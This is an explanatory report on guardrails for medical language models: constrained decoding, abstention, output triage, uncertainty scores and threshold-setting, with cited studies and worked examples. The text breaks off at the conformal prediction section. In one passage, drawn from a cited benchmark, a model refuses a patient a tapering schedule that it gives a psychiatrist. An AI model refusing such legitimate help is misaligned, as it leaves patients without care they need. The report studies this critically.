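# Abstention, constrained decoding and uncertainty-based triage as guardrails for generative medical AI

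## What are the three guardrails, and which failures are they meant to stop?

Generative medical AI is software that writes clinical text, such as replies to patients, summaries of hospital visits, radiology reports, billing codes, and advice on how soon someone should see a doctor. Most of it runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce similar text. Some of what these models write is wrong, and these errors can harm patients.

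Developers therefore put guardrails around the model. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to intervene to reduce a risk. This report covers three guardrails. Constrained decoding makes certain outputs impossible to generate. Abstention withholds outputs that are probably wrong. Uncertainty-based triage sorts outputs by how doubtful they are and sends the doubtful ones to a clinician.

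### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far (the question, the instructions, anything the hospital has supplied from the patient's record, and the answer up to that point) the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

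P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a draft has reached the words "Take your methotrexate once a", and the model gives "week" a probability of 0.90 and "day" 0.07 (made-up figures). People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate weekly, and some have died from taking it daily by mistake. If the model picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, about seven drafts in a hundred would continue with "day", and the sentence would be just as grammatical and sound just as sure. No step checks the word against the prescription. Including the prescription in the supplied text only shifts the probabilities, usually in the right direction. The review *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* points out that developers train these models to predict plausible language rather than clinical outcomes, and that the models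 have fabricated drug interactions and references.

Cleaner training text would not cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, show that plausible falsehoods ("hallucinations", in the field's vocabulary) arise even when every training document is true. Their proof turns generation into a yes-or-no test. Take a mixture, half of it true statements and half random plausible errors, and count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. This makeshift classifier will misjudge some share of the mixture, and that share sets a floor under the model's own errors:

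rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − correction terms

The corrections are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So the model must make errors wherever no classifier could tell true statements from false ones. The paper uses birthdays as an example because a person's name doesn't predict their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Medicine has many similar facts, such as an interaction described in a single case report, which may be no more predictable than a birthday.

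Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns none, so developers who tune their models to score well on these tests train them to guess.

### Six ways a medical output can fail

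The best-known failure is hallucination, in which a model invents a fact. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* measured hallucination rates of 23 to 25% in four of the small open models it tested on summarising reports of operations to remove a clot from a brain artery. The models most often invented which side the vessel was on. One model named an artery that the report did not mention.

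An omitted finding is harder to notice, because every sentence that remains may be true. A summary of an emergency visit might leave out a lung nodule that the radiologist saw on the scan. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 visits and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found both inventions and omissions, and rated the average error as unlikely to do much harm. *First, do NOHARM*, a preprint by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), tested newer systems on questions that generalist doctors had sent to specialists, and its results were more worrying. Depending on the system, following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the advice lacked an action the patient needed. A guardrail that checks only what the text says will miss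 most of these omissions.

An error in the drug, dose or directions can be a single word. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives the example of a tablet whose directions read "apply" where the pharmacy's catalogue has "take".

A reply can also get every medical fact right but miss the urgency. *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) had six radiation oncologists assess GPT-4's draft replies to simulated messages from cancer patients. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors saw a risk of severe harm if the draft were sent unedited, and in one they saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it.

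A malformed record matters when another program has to process it. If a model puts the dose in the drug-name field of a prescription entry, or leaves out a closing bracket, the receiving software may reject the entry or file it wrongly.

The last failure is an answer given without enough information. *Using large language model to guide patients* describes a patient who asks for a COVID-19 antiviral but does not say when the symptoms began. The prescriber needs that date to judge eligibility, so the draft should ask for it, because a yes or no would be a guess. Models are poor at asking such questions. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, reviewers of AI drafts in primary care marked information gathering as a limitation in 52 of 139 replies to general messages (37.4%). The model had the patient's medication list but no clinic notes. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*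 (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Dartmouth College, also found that questions to the patient were among the things models drafted worst. Giving the model documents to search only partly solves this. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of how models assess liver injury from drugs, notes that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate what they show.

### One drafted reply, three guardrails

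Hospitals already use software that drafts replies to patients. The review *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of it from 2023 to 2025. The live pilots were mostly in the inbox of Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. Clinicians in those pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all that they used. Seegmiller and colleagues describe the usual process, in which the model drafts a reply from the patient's message and a summary of the record, and the clinician edits and sends it.

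In an invented case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis writes that she forgot Monday's methotrexate and asks whether she may take it today. She adds that she has had a fever and a sore throat since the weekend. The fever matters more than her question, because methotrexate can suppress the bone marrow and make serious infection more likely. The software prompts the model for a short structured record (drug, dose, frequency, urgency) and a reply in ordinary sentences.

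Constrained decoding acts while the model is generating. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of every token that would break a fixed rule to zero, so the choice is made from the rest. The rules here might allow only names from her medication list in the drug field, only her prescribed frequency in the frequency field, and only "routine", "same day" or "emergency" in the urgency field. "Once a day" then cannot appear as the frequency, and the record cannot come out malformed. Dong and colleagues describe tools, such as Guidance, that let a developer write such rules as a list of choices, a grammar, or a regular expression (a compact pattern that a string must match). Constrained decoding cannot stop an error that the rules permit, such as "routine", which is an allowed urgency value but the wrong one for this patient.

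Abstention happens after the draft is written. The system calculates an uncertainty score for the draft, which should be higher when the text is more likely to be wrong, and withholds the draft if the score passes a threshold. Releasing only text that the score indicates is reliable enough is called selective generation. The score can flag errors that no rule was written to prevent, such as bad advice about the missed dose. It may also identify a single doubtful sentence, which the system then drops while keeping the rest. But abstention only withholds text, so if the system did nothing more, the woman with the fever would get no reply.

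Output triage settles what happens next. It takes the results of the rules and the score and sorts the draft, before anyone reads it, into one of four groups:

- release: the draft appears in the clinician's inbox, ready to edit;
- repair: the software tells the model what was wrong and has it write again, as the toolkit Guardrails AI can do;
- review: a clinician gets the draft with a warning and the doubtful passage marked;
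- block: the clinician gets the patient's message and no draft.

A system defers when it withholds its answer and hands the case to a clinician. Cases must be sorted before anyone reads the system's drafts, because a draft influences whoever reads it. Chen and colleagues found that when doctors edited GPT-4's drafts, the resulting replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the replies doctors wrote unaided.

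The rules and the score also return different kinds of result. A hard guardrail returns a yes or no, such as whether the drug is on the patient's list, while a soft guardrail returns a degree of doubt that somebody has to compare with a threshold. These terms follow Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, who built both kinds for reports of drug side effects. The online pharmacy's check is a hard guardrail, so the system stops and offers no suggestion if the extracted directions conflict with the catalogue. Hard guardrails are easier to audit, but they only work for errors that somebody has anticipated and can check against a reference, and there is often no such reference for a missed emergency.

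Output triage assesses the quality of a generated draft, whereas patient triage, a much older practice, sorts patients by how urgently they need care. The urgency of a message doesn't determine the quality of the draft, so a routine question about refills can produce a draft that the system should block, even when a message about chest pain produces a sound one. The methotrexate message needs both kinds of triage, and it should go first in the queue whatever happens to the draft.

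### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk measure the performance of a system that sometimes withholds its answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines both for image classifiers, and the definitions also apply to generative medical AI. The paper treats the system as a pair of functions: f produces an answer, and g returns 1 to release it or 0 to withhold it. Coverage is the average of g, or the share of inputs the system answers itself. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it releases.

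Suppose a model drafts ten answers, the guardrail releases eight, and one of the eight is wrong. Coverage is 8/10, or 80%, and selective risk is 1/8, or 12.5%. Selective risk leaves out the two withheld answers, but whether the guardrail helped depends on them. If both were wrong, the model made three errors in ten, and abstention cut the error rate from 30% to 12.5%. If both were right, abstention raised the error rate from 10% to 12.5% and deprived two patients of a good answer.

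A stricter threshold might release only five of the ten answers, all of them right, for a selective risk of zero at 50% coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk is not very informative without its coverage, because almost any system can look accurate if it answers only the easiest questions.

### What withholding costs

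A system that never answers is at the far end of that curve, making no errors but helping nobody. Kalai and colleagues have to address this case in their proof because their bound on errors doesn't hold for a model that always outputs "I don't know", since such a model fails at modelling language.

*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) assigns a penalty to abstaining. The paper is about models that predict diagnoses and was written before generative models reached clinics, but the same arithmetic applies. A right answer has a penalty of 0, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and an abstention has a penalty of α, a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, its average penalty is p, so the system should answer whenever p is below α. If α is zero, the best policy is never to answer a question that carries any doubt.

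In medicine, withholding an answer usually has a downside. Wu and colleagues included in their benchmark a hypothetical adviser who always recommends doing nothing. That advice had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model in their main comparison. The figure applies to patients for whom nobody acts. A deferral is milder because a clinician still sees the case, but it takes up the clinician's time and makes the patient wait.

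Some patients have no clinician to take over when a model declines to answer. The preprint *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores harm from what a model leaves out as well as from what it gets wrong. In one scenario, a patient has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years. The psychiatrist has retired, the GP will not prescribe the drug, the next appointment is six weeks away and ten days of pills remain. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In five graded replies, Anthropic's Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription, but refused each time to give a tapering schedule. When a psychiatrist was presented as asking about the same case, all five replies included one. According to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is too short for a safe taper, so it is arguable how much the patient lost. Gringras also wrote the scenarios so that caution would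 conflict with need, so they cannot show how often that conflict arises in ordinary messages. The refusals came from the model's training rather than from a score and a threshold, but a threshold set with α too low would leave this patient in the same position.

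## How can a system estimate that an answer is wrong?

Abstention and output triage both depend on an uncertainty score. Because nobody has checked the answer yet, the system has to derive this score from the model. It can read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, prompt the model for a confidence score, run the same question several times and compare the answers, or examine the network's internal activations. Several of these methods measure confidence, which can be inverted to give uncertainty.

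### Ranking and calibration

One way to judge an uncertainty score is by whether it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5.

A score is calibrated if a reader can take its numbers at face value, so that 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

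calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One score assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 97% would release the seven right answers and withhold the rest. But its average confidence is 97.8% when only 70% of the answers are right, a calibration error of 0.278. Another score assigns 70% to all ten answers. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold releases either all ten answers or none.

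For sorting drafts, ranking matters more than calibration, because developers can choose the threshold by testing it on labelled cases. Calibration matters when somebody uses the number itself. The rule from Kompa and colleagues, to answer whenever the probability of error is below the penalty for abstaining, requires a true probability, and so does a clinician who sees "95% confident" beside a diagnosis. Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. If labelled cases show that answers scored at 99% are right only 80% of the time, the software can display 80% instead, but this correction cannot help when right and wrong answers get the same score.

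### Token probabilities

The cheapest scores use the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. Their product, the probability of the whole answer, shrinks with every added token, so long answers would always look doubtful. Most scores therefore correct for length. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the m token probabilities:

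confidence = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ) ÷ m]

A system can score an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the reciprocal of which is the perplexity. It can instead use the plain average or the lowest probability in the answer. Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model did not choose. At each step it equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible tokens, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

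*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested token probability on multiple-choice questions, where it is easiest to use. Nine models answered 2,522 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and the researchers recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. The AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers ranged from about 0.7 for the weakest models to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

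GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right. Above the best threshold, 98% of its answers were right, and below it 66% were. Based on the published rates, answering only above this threshold gives a coverage of about 72% and cuts the error rate from 11% to a selective risk of 2%. A serious drawback is that two thirds of the withheld answers were right. The threshold also rounds to 100%, so a reader who saw "99% likely" next to an answer would not guess that it belonged to the doubtful group. The researchers picked the threshold on the same questions they reported, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new ones.

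In these tests, each answer was a single letter. Free text is harder because, as the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, many strings of tokens can express the same meaning, and token probability reflects uncertainty about both the wording and the facts. For example, a model may split its probability between "full blood count" and "CBC", giving each a middling value, although they are the same test.

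Long medical terms cause the opposite problem, because averaging their token probabilities can make a wrong answer look confident. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The term took five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first, "Ant", but the spelling then left few options, so the later tokens had very high probabilities. The average was 0.754, which looks fairly confident. With made-up figures of 0.10 for the first token and 0.99 for the other four, the average is 0.81, the geometric mean 0.63 and the minimum 0.10. The minimum would catch this error, but it seems little better in general. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared scores on clinical questions and found negligible differences between the average and the minimum.

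A deeper objection appears in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025): "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate, before a test result comes back, of how likely the patient is to have the disease. Next-word, or token, probability is an estimate of how likely a word is to come next in similar text, so the two may differ.

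### Asking the model for its confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. This works with any model and adds at most one short request. In tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, however, these ratings were poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Every model typically gave a figure between 90 and 100, nearly always a multiple of five, whether its answer was right or wrong. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 and was well below that of the token probability for all nine models.

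Newer models may do better. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including three from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5). Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The researchers then sent the question and the answer back to the model and asked for a confidence figure, so that judging was separate from answering.

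Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.060, and got 88.6% of its answers right. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with a calibration error of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but was overconfident and had a calibration error of 0.094. The older GPT-4o had the highest, 0.127. Calibration error varied more by specialty than by model, averaging 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

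Small calibration errors like these are weak evidence that a model's stated confidence can pick out its wrong answers. A model that is right 91% of the time and always gives "91" as its confidence has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Boie and colleagues did not report the AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether these models' stated confidence would work as a guardrail.

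P(True) is a variant of the same idea. The system shows the model its own answer, prompts it to judge the answer true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This requires token probabilities, but a system can instead repeat the prompt and count how often the model answers "True", as Ren and colleagues did. In their tests with the open model Llama-3.1, P(True) did not rise reliably with accuracy on any of three medical datasets.

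### Agreement among repeated samples

A language model that draws its tokens at random can give different answers to the same question. If it gives the same answer almost every time, that answer is more likely to be right than if the answers vary widely. The simplest confidence score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so eight matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.8.

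*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early medical test, done at Google, of using agreement between a model's answers to decide when to withhold one. The model, Flan-PaLM, has 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and answered 67.6% of the four-option MedQA questions correctly. The researchers sampled 41 answers to each question, each with its own written reasoning, and withheld the answer when too few samples matched. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose as they withheld more, up to 82.5% with 45% of the questions deferred, which is a selective risk of 17.5% at 55% coverage.

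If the model was also right on about 67.6% of all the questions in this test, roughly half of the answers it withheld were right. Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary, and it is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4o scored higher on MedQA without withholding any answers. It did show that agreement gives some information about medical errors, and researchers have used the same design many times since.

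Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but free-text answers require a method for deciding whether two of them agree. Savage, Wang and colleagues tried two methods in a 2024 preprint, *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*. In the first, GPT-4 read 15 sampled answers, found the most common one and counted how many agreed with it. In the second, a smaller model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score was the average similarity between the embeddings.

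One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on questions without answer options: 418 adapted from MedQA, 200 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios written at Stanford. Two doctors graded each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements. Open-ended questions are a more realistic test than multiple choice, but they still don't reproduce hospital conditions. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) argues that question answering differs from work with real health records.

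Agreement was usually the best score, although stated confidence did better for diagnosis with Llama 3 and token probability did better for treatment with Llama 2. Agreement's highest AUROC for diagnosis was 0.79 with GPT-4, 0.77 with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.68 with Llama 3. For choosing a treatment, it was 0.71 with GPT-4, 0.68 with GPT-3.5, 0.56 with Llama 2 and 0.75 with Llama 3. Even at 0.79, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in about one in five comparisons.

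Savage and colleagues suggest that treatment questions are harder to score because several treatments are often partly right, but only one counts as best. A model may vary its answers among reasonable options, or settle on one that the graders reject.

Of the two ways of measuring agreement, embeddings were slightly better at ranking answers, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 against 0.66 to 0.74 for GPT-4's counts. But the embeddings were badly calibrated because almost all their similarity values lay between 0.8 and 1.0, while the counts came much closer to the true share of right answers. Savage and colleagues recommend embeddings only for users who have enough reference cases to recalibrate them.

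### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers disagrees in meaning rather than in wording. It uses all the answers, whereas the share of matching answers ignores how the others are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the measure at Oxford (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

The woman in the earlier example takes methotrexate and has a fever and a sore throat. A system asks the model ten times which test she needs first. In this invented set of answers, seven recommend a full blood count in different words, such as "CBC today" and "check her blood count". Two recommend a throat swab, and one recommends a chest X-ray.

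The system puts two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and a separate model trained for this task judges whether that holds. The system has to check both directions because "a blood count and a throat swab" entails "a blood count", but the reverse does not hold, and a patient who gets only the blood count has missed a test.

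The result is three clusters, of 7, 2 and 1 answers, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Semantic entropy is the entropy of those shares:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
= 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230
= 0.80

If all ten answers recommended a blood count, they would form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten meant different things, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Clustering by meaning matters because a system that compared exact wording would also get 2.30 for ten blood-count answers that were each worded differently. Entropy also rises when the minority answers are more scattered. Clusters of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same 70% agreement as the example, but a higher entropy of 0.94.

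The original method can weight each answer by the probability the model gave it, which requires token probabilities. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a discrete version that only counts answers, as in the example, so it works with any model that returns text. Either way, the system must generate ten answers instead of one. Comparing every pair in both directions then takes up to 90 entailment checks, although a much smaller model can do the checking.

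Testoni and Calixto ran the largest medical comparison of semantic entropy with scores that need less computation. They used ten open models and 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, and sampled ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy gave the best results overall. On the more common specialties, its AUROC for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for average token probability. For another reasoning model, s1.1-32B, the figures were 0.86 and 0.74. The models wrote out their answers in full, but each question came with four options, and the researchers grouped the answers by the option chosen. The results therefore support the entropy part of the method, but provide little evidence about how well entailment models can group medical answers written without options.

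The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the best at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, but its calibration was nearly the worst. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it answered only about 51% of the questions correctly, yet its semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than any larger model's did. A high AUROC is therefore not enough to make a model a good choice. When half of a model's answers are wrong, a guardrail that catches most of them will still leave about half the questions unanswered.

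### Cheaper signals from a single answer

Sampling ten answers is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to get the same information from one. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. An accuracy probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains the probe to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. This requires sampling several answers to each training question, but it doesn't require an answer key, and the trained probe needs only one answer.

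These probes could predict hallucinations, and they generalized better to new kinds of question than accuracy probes did. The hidden states contained some of the predictive information before the model generated the first word of its answer, which might let a system defer a question without drafting an answer. But this evidence comes from general questions, and the medical comparisons by Savage and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Testoni and Calixto did not include probes.

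Testoni and Calixto tested a simpler method on the two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They counted the tokens, self-posed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a regression to these counts using the 40% of questions set aside for training. On the rest, its AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC, but the regression needed one answer per question instead of ten and had a lower calibration error for both models. The method needs labelled answers for training, and they tested it on only two models.

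### What a closed model allows

Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computers and read its probabilities and hidden states. A closed model runs on the vendor's computers, and customers see only what the vendor's interface returns, which includes token probabilities for some models and is only text for others. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because neither interface returned token probabilities at the time. Ren and colleagues could compute 27 scores on Llama-3.1 but only 11 on the closed GPT-4.1.

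| Score | What the system does | Access to the model | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Reads the probabilities at each step | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Prompts for a number from 0 to 100 | Text only | At most one short request |
| P(True) | Prompts the model to judge its answer true or false | Token probabilities, or text only if repeated | One or more short requests |
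| Agreement | Counts samples that match the most common answer | Text only | 15 samples in Savage and colleagues, 41 in Singhal and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | Groups samples by meaning and measures the spread | Text only for the discrete version | About ten samples, plus entailment checks |
| Probe | Runs a small classifier on the hidden states | Hidden states | Almost none after training |

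A hospital whose model returns only text must therefore rely on stated confidence or sampling. Stated confidence is cheap but often ranks answers poorly by how likely they are to be correct, while sampling multiplies the cost of every answer. Ten samples per answer may be affordable for a few difficult referrals, but the cost and delay could be too great for thousands of patient messages a day.

### The best score depends on the cases

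Ren and colleagues studied how the scores change as a consultation goes on. They converted three datasets into open-ended diagnosis tasks: 171 synthetic cases from DDXPlus, 231 real doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD and 181 MedQA cases. They revealed each case in steps, from a single line to the full case, and had the model give a diagnosis at each step.

No type of score did best on all three datasets. Stated confidence had the highest AUROCs on DDXPlus and MediTOD but did poorly on MedQA, where agreement among samples did best. With Llama-3.1, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.766 on MedQA but only 0.501, about chance, on DDXPlus. It is therefore risky to choose a score based on exam results and assume it will work in a clinic.

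The prompt can also change a confidence score. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, derived confidence from the entropy of the models' estimates of where in the brain seizures began. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised average confidence by 13.75%, and adding an epilepsy specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%. High confidence did not guarantee a correct answer in the study. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore release too many answers after somebody edits the prompt.

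Ren and colleagues argue that medical scores should also measure whether the model has enough information. A patient who reports only stomach pain and a fever might have food poisoning, appendicitis or a urinary infection. A diagnosis of food poisoning would be a guess at that point, even if it turned out to be right.

Their own method, MedConf, tries to account for this. The model makes a diagnosis, and the software retrieves medical texts about it. The model uses these texts to list the expected symptoms, marks each as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient has said, and bases its confidence on that list. In their example, a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever fits, but several decisive symptoms are missing, so the confidence is 30 out of 100.

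On DDXPlus with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other 27 methods. Ren and colleagues report that it also beat the best of them. No independent group has confirmed these results yet.

### Errors that every sample shares

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another sample would probably give a different one. Semantic entropy can detect these because the sampled answers vary in meaning, but it can't detect an error the model makes every time. If all ten answers about the woman on methotrexate recommended a throat swab and none mentioned a blood count, they would form one cluster with an entropy of zero, the same as if all ten had been right.

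This happens because the samples are not independent. They all come from the same trained model, so a mistake it has learned can appear in every one of them. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the samples ought to vary, but a model that has seen flu far more often in training may answer "flu" nearly every time. The agreement then reflects how common flu is in the training data and is weak evidence about what this patient has.

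*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by the agreement and entropy of repeated samples. Stronger models (OpenAI's o1, Gemini-pro and two DeepSeek models) were overconfident on its clinical problems despite low accuracy, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

Drawing more samples would not help detect a mistake the model has learned, because the model would repeat it in the new samples too. Semantic entropy gives these errors a score of zero, so a probe trained to predict that score should have the same weakness. Such errors are not rare. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found that of 746 MedQA answers on which all eight samples agreed, 100 were wrong.

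## How is the abstention threshold set, and what can be guaranteed?

An uncertainty score ranks answers, but someone must still set the threshold for abstaining. A hospital can do this by weighing the consequences of errors against those of deferrals. It can also set a limit on selective risk and use labelled cases to find a threshold that stays within it. However, a threshold that meets the limit on a few hundred cases may, by chance, exceed it on the next few hundred. Two statistical methods, conformal prediction and Learn-then-Test, account for this chance variation, provided that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

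### The cost rule

The oldest rule comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave a weight to each kind of error, rejection and correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest average cost. If a correct answer costs nothing, the system should answer only when

probability of error × cost of an error < cost of deferring

Suppose a hospital judges that a wrong reply does 50 units of harm on average, and that a deferral does 2 units of harm through clinician time and waiting (invented figures). The system should then answer when the probability of error is below 2/50, or 4%. A draft with a 3% chance of being wrong has an expected harm of 1.5 units, less than deferring, while a draft with a 6% chance has an expected harm of 3 units, more than deferring. This is the rule from Kompa and colleagues with α set to 0.04.

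Correct answers may have a cost too, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, allow in their notation. Somebody may have to read and sign each draft, for instance. The limit then becomes

(cost of deferring − cost of a correct answer) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If reading a correct draft costs 1 unit, the limit falls from 4% to 1/49, or about 2%.

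The rule needs the true probability of error, which nobody has. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this objection, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. These errors can be large. For example, a 4% limit on the probability of error, applied to GPT-4o's raw token probabilities, would release an answer at 97%, which Bentegeac and colleagues put in the doubtful group in their tests.

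The costs are hard to state as well, because patient harm and doctors' time have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare the cost rule with two alternatives that avoid this problem. A developer can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that the best policy in all three cases is to release an answer when its risk is below some cutoff and withhold it when its risk is above. To apply such a cutoff, a system needs only a score that correctly ranks answers by risk.

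The cutoffs differ, though. If five drafts have error probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 8%, the cost rule with a 4% limit releases the first three. A 4% limit on selective risk can release all five, because their average is exactly 4%, even though by the hospital's own figures it would be better to defer the last two. At the same percentage, a limit on selective risk is therefore looser than the cost rule, and nearly all the guarantees in this field are limits on selective risk.

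### The risk-coverage curve and its area

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a developer sorts labelled answers from most to least certain, releases them one at a time and calculates the selective risk after each. Suppose there are ten answers and the fourth and ninth are wrong. Selective risk is zero up to 30% coverage, rises to 25% at 40%, falls to 12.5% at 80%, and rises again to 22% at 90%. Withholding more answers therefore does not always lower selective risk, and with this ranking a threshold at 40% coverage would be worse than one at 80%.

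The area under the curve (AURC) summarises all the thresholds in one number, and lower is better. For N answers it is

AURC = (1/N) × sum over k = 1 to N of (errors among the k most certain answers ÷ k)

In the example, the area is 0.131. If the same two errors had come last in the ranking, it would be 0.031. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected selective risk at a randomly chosen coverage.

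An error ranked first by confidence counts in every term of that average, including the one where it is the only answer released. Among ten answers, it adds 0.293 to the area, while an error in last place adds 0.010, a ratio of 29 to 1. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this gives confident errors too much weight. They divide the released errors by all N cases instead of by the k released ones, which reduces the ratio to 10 to 1 and turns the area into the average risk that an error gets through undetected. When they compared 13 confidence scores, this change substantially altered the rankings on five of six datasets. If one score beats another by a small margin in AURC, the result may therefore depend on the choice of measure.

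Either area is useful for comparing scores, but a hospital will run the system at one threshold, so it needs the coverage and selective risk at that threshold. Among the thresholds with selective risk under 4% on the labelled cases, it could choose the one with the highest coverage, but this search favours thresholds whose risk on those cases is low by chance.

### Conformal prediction

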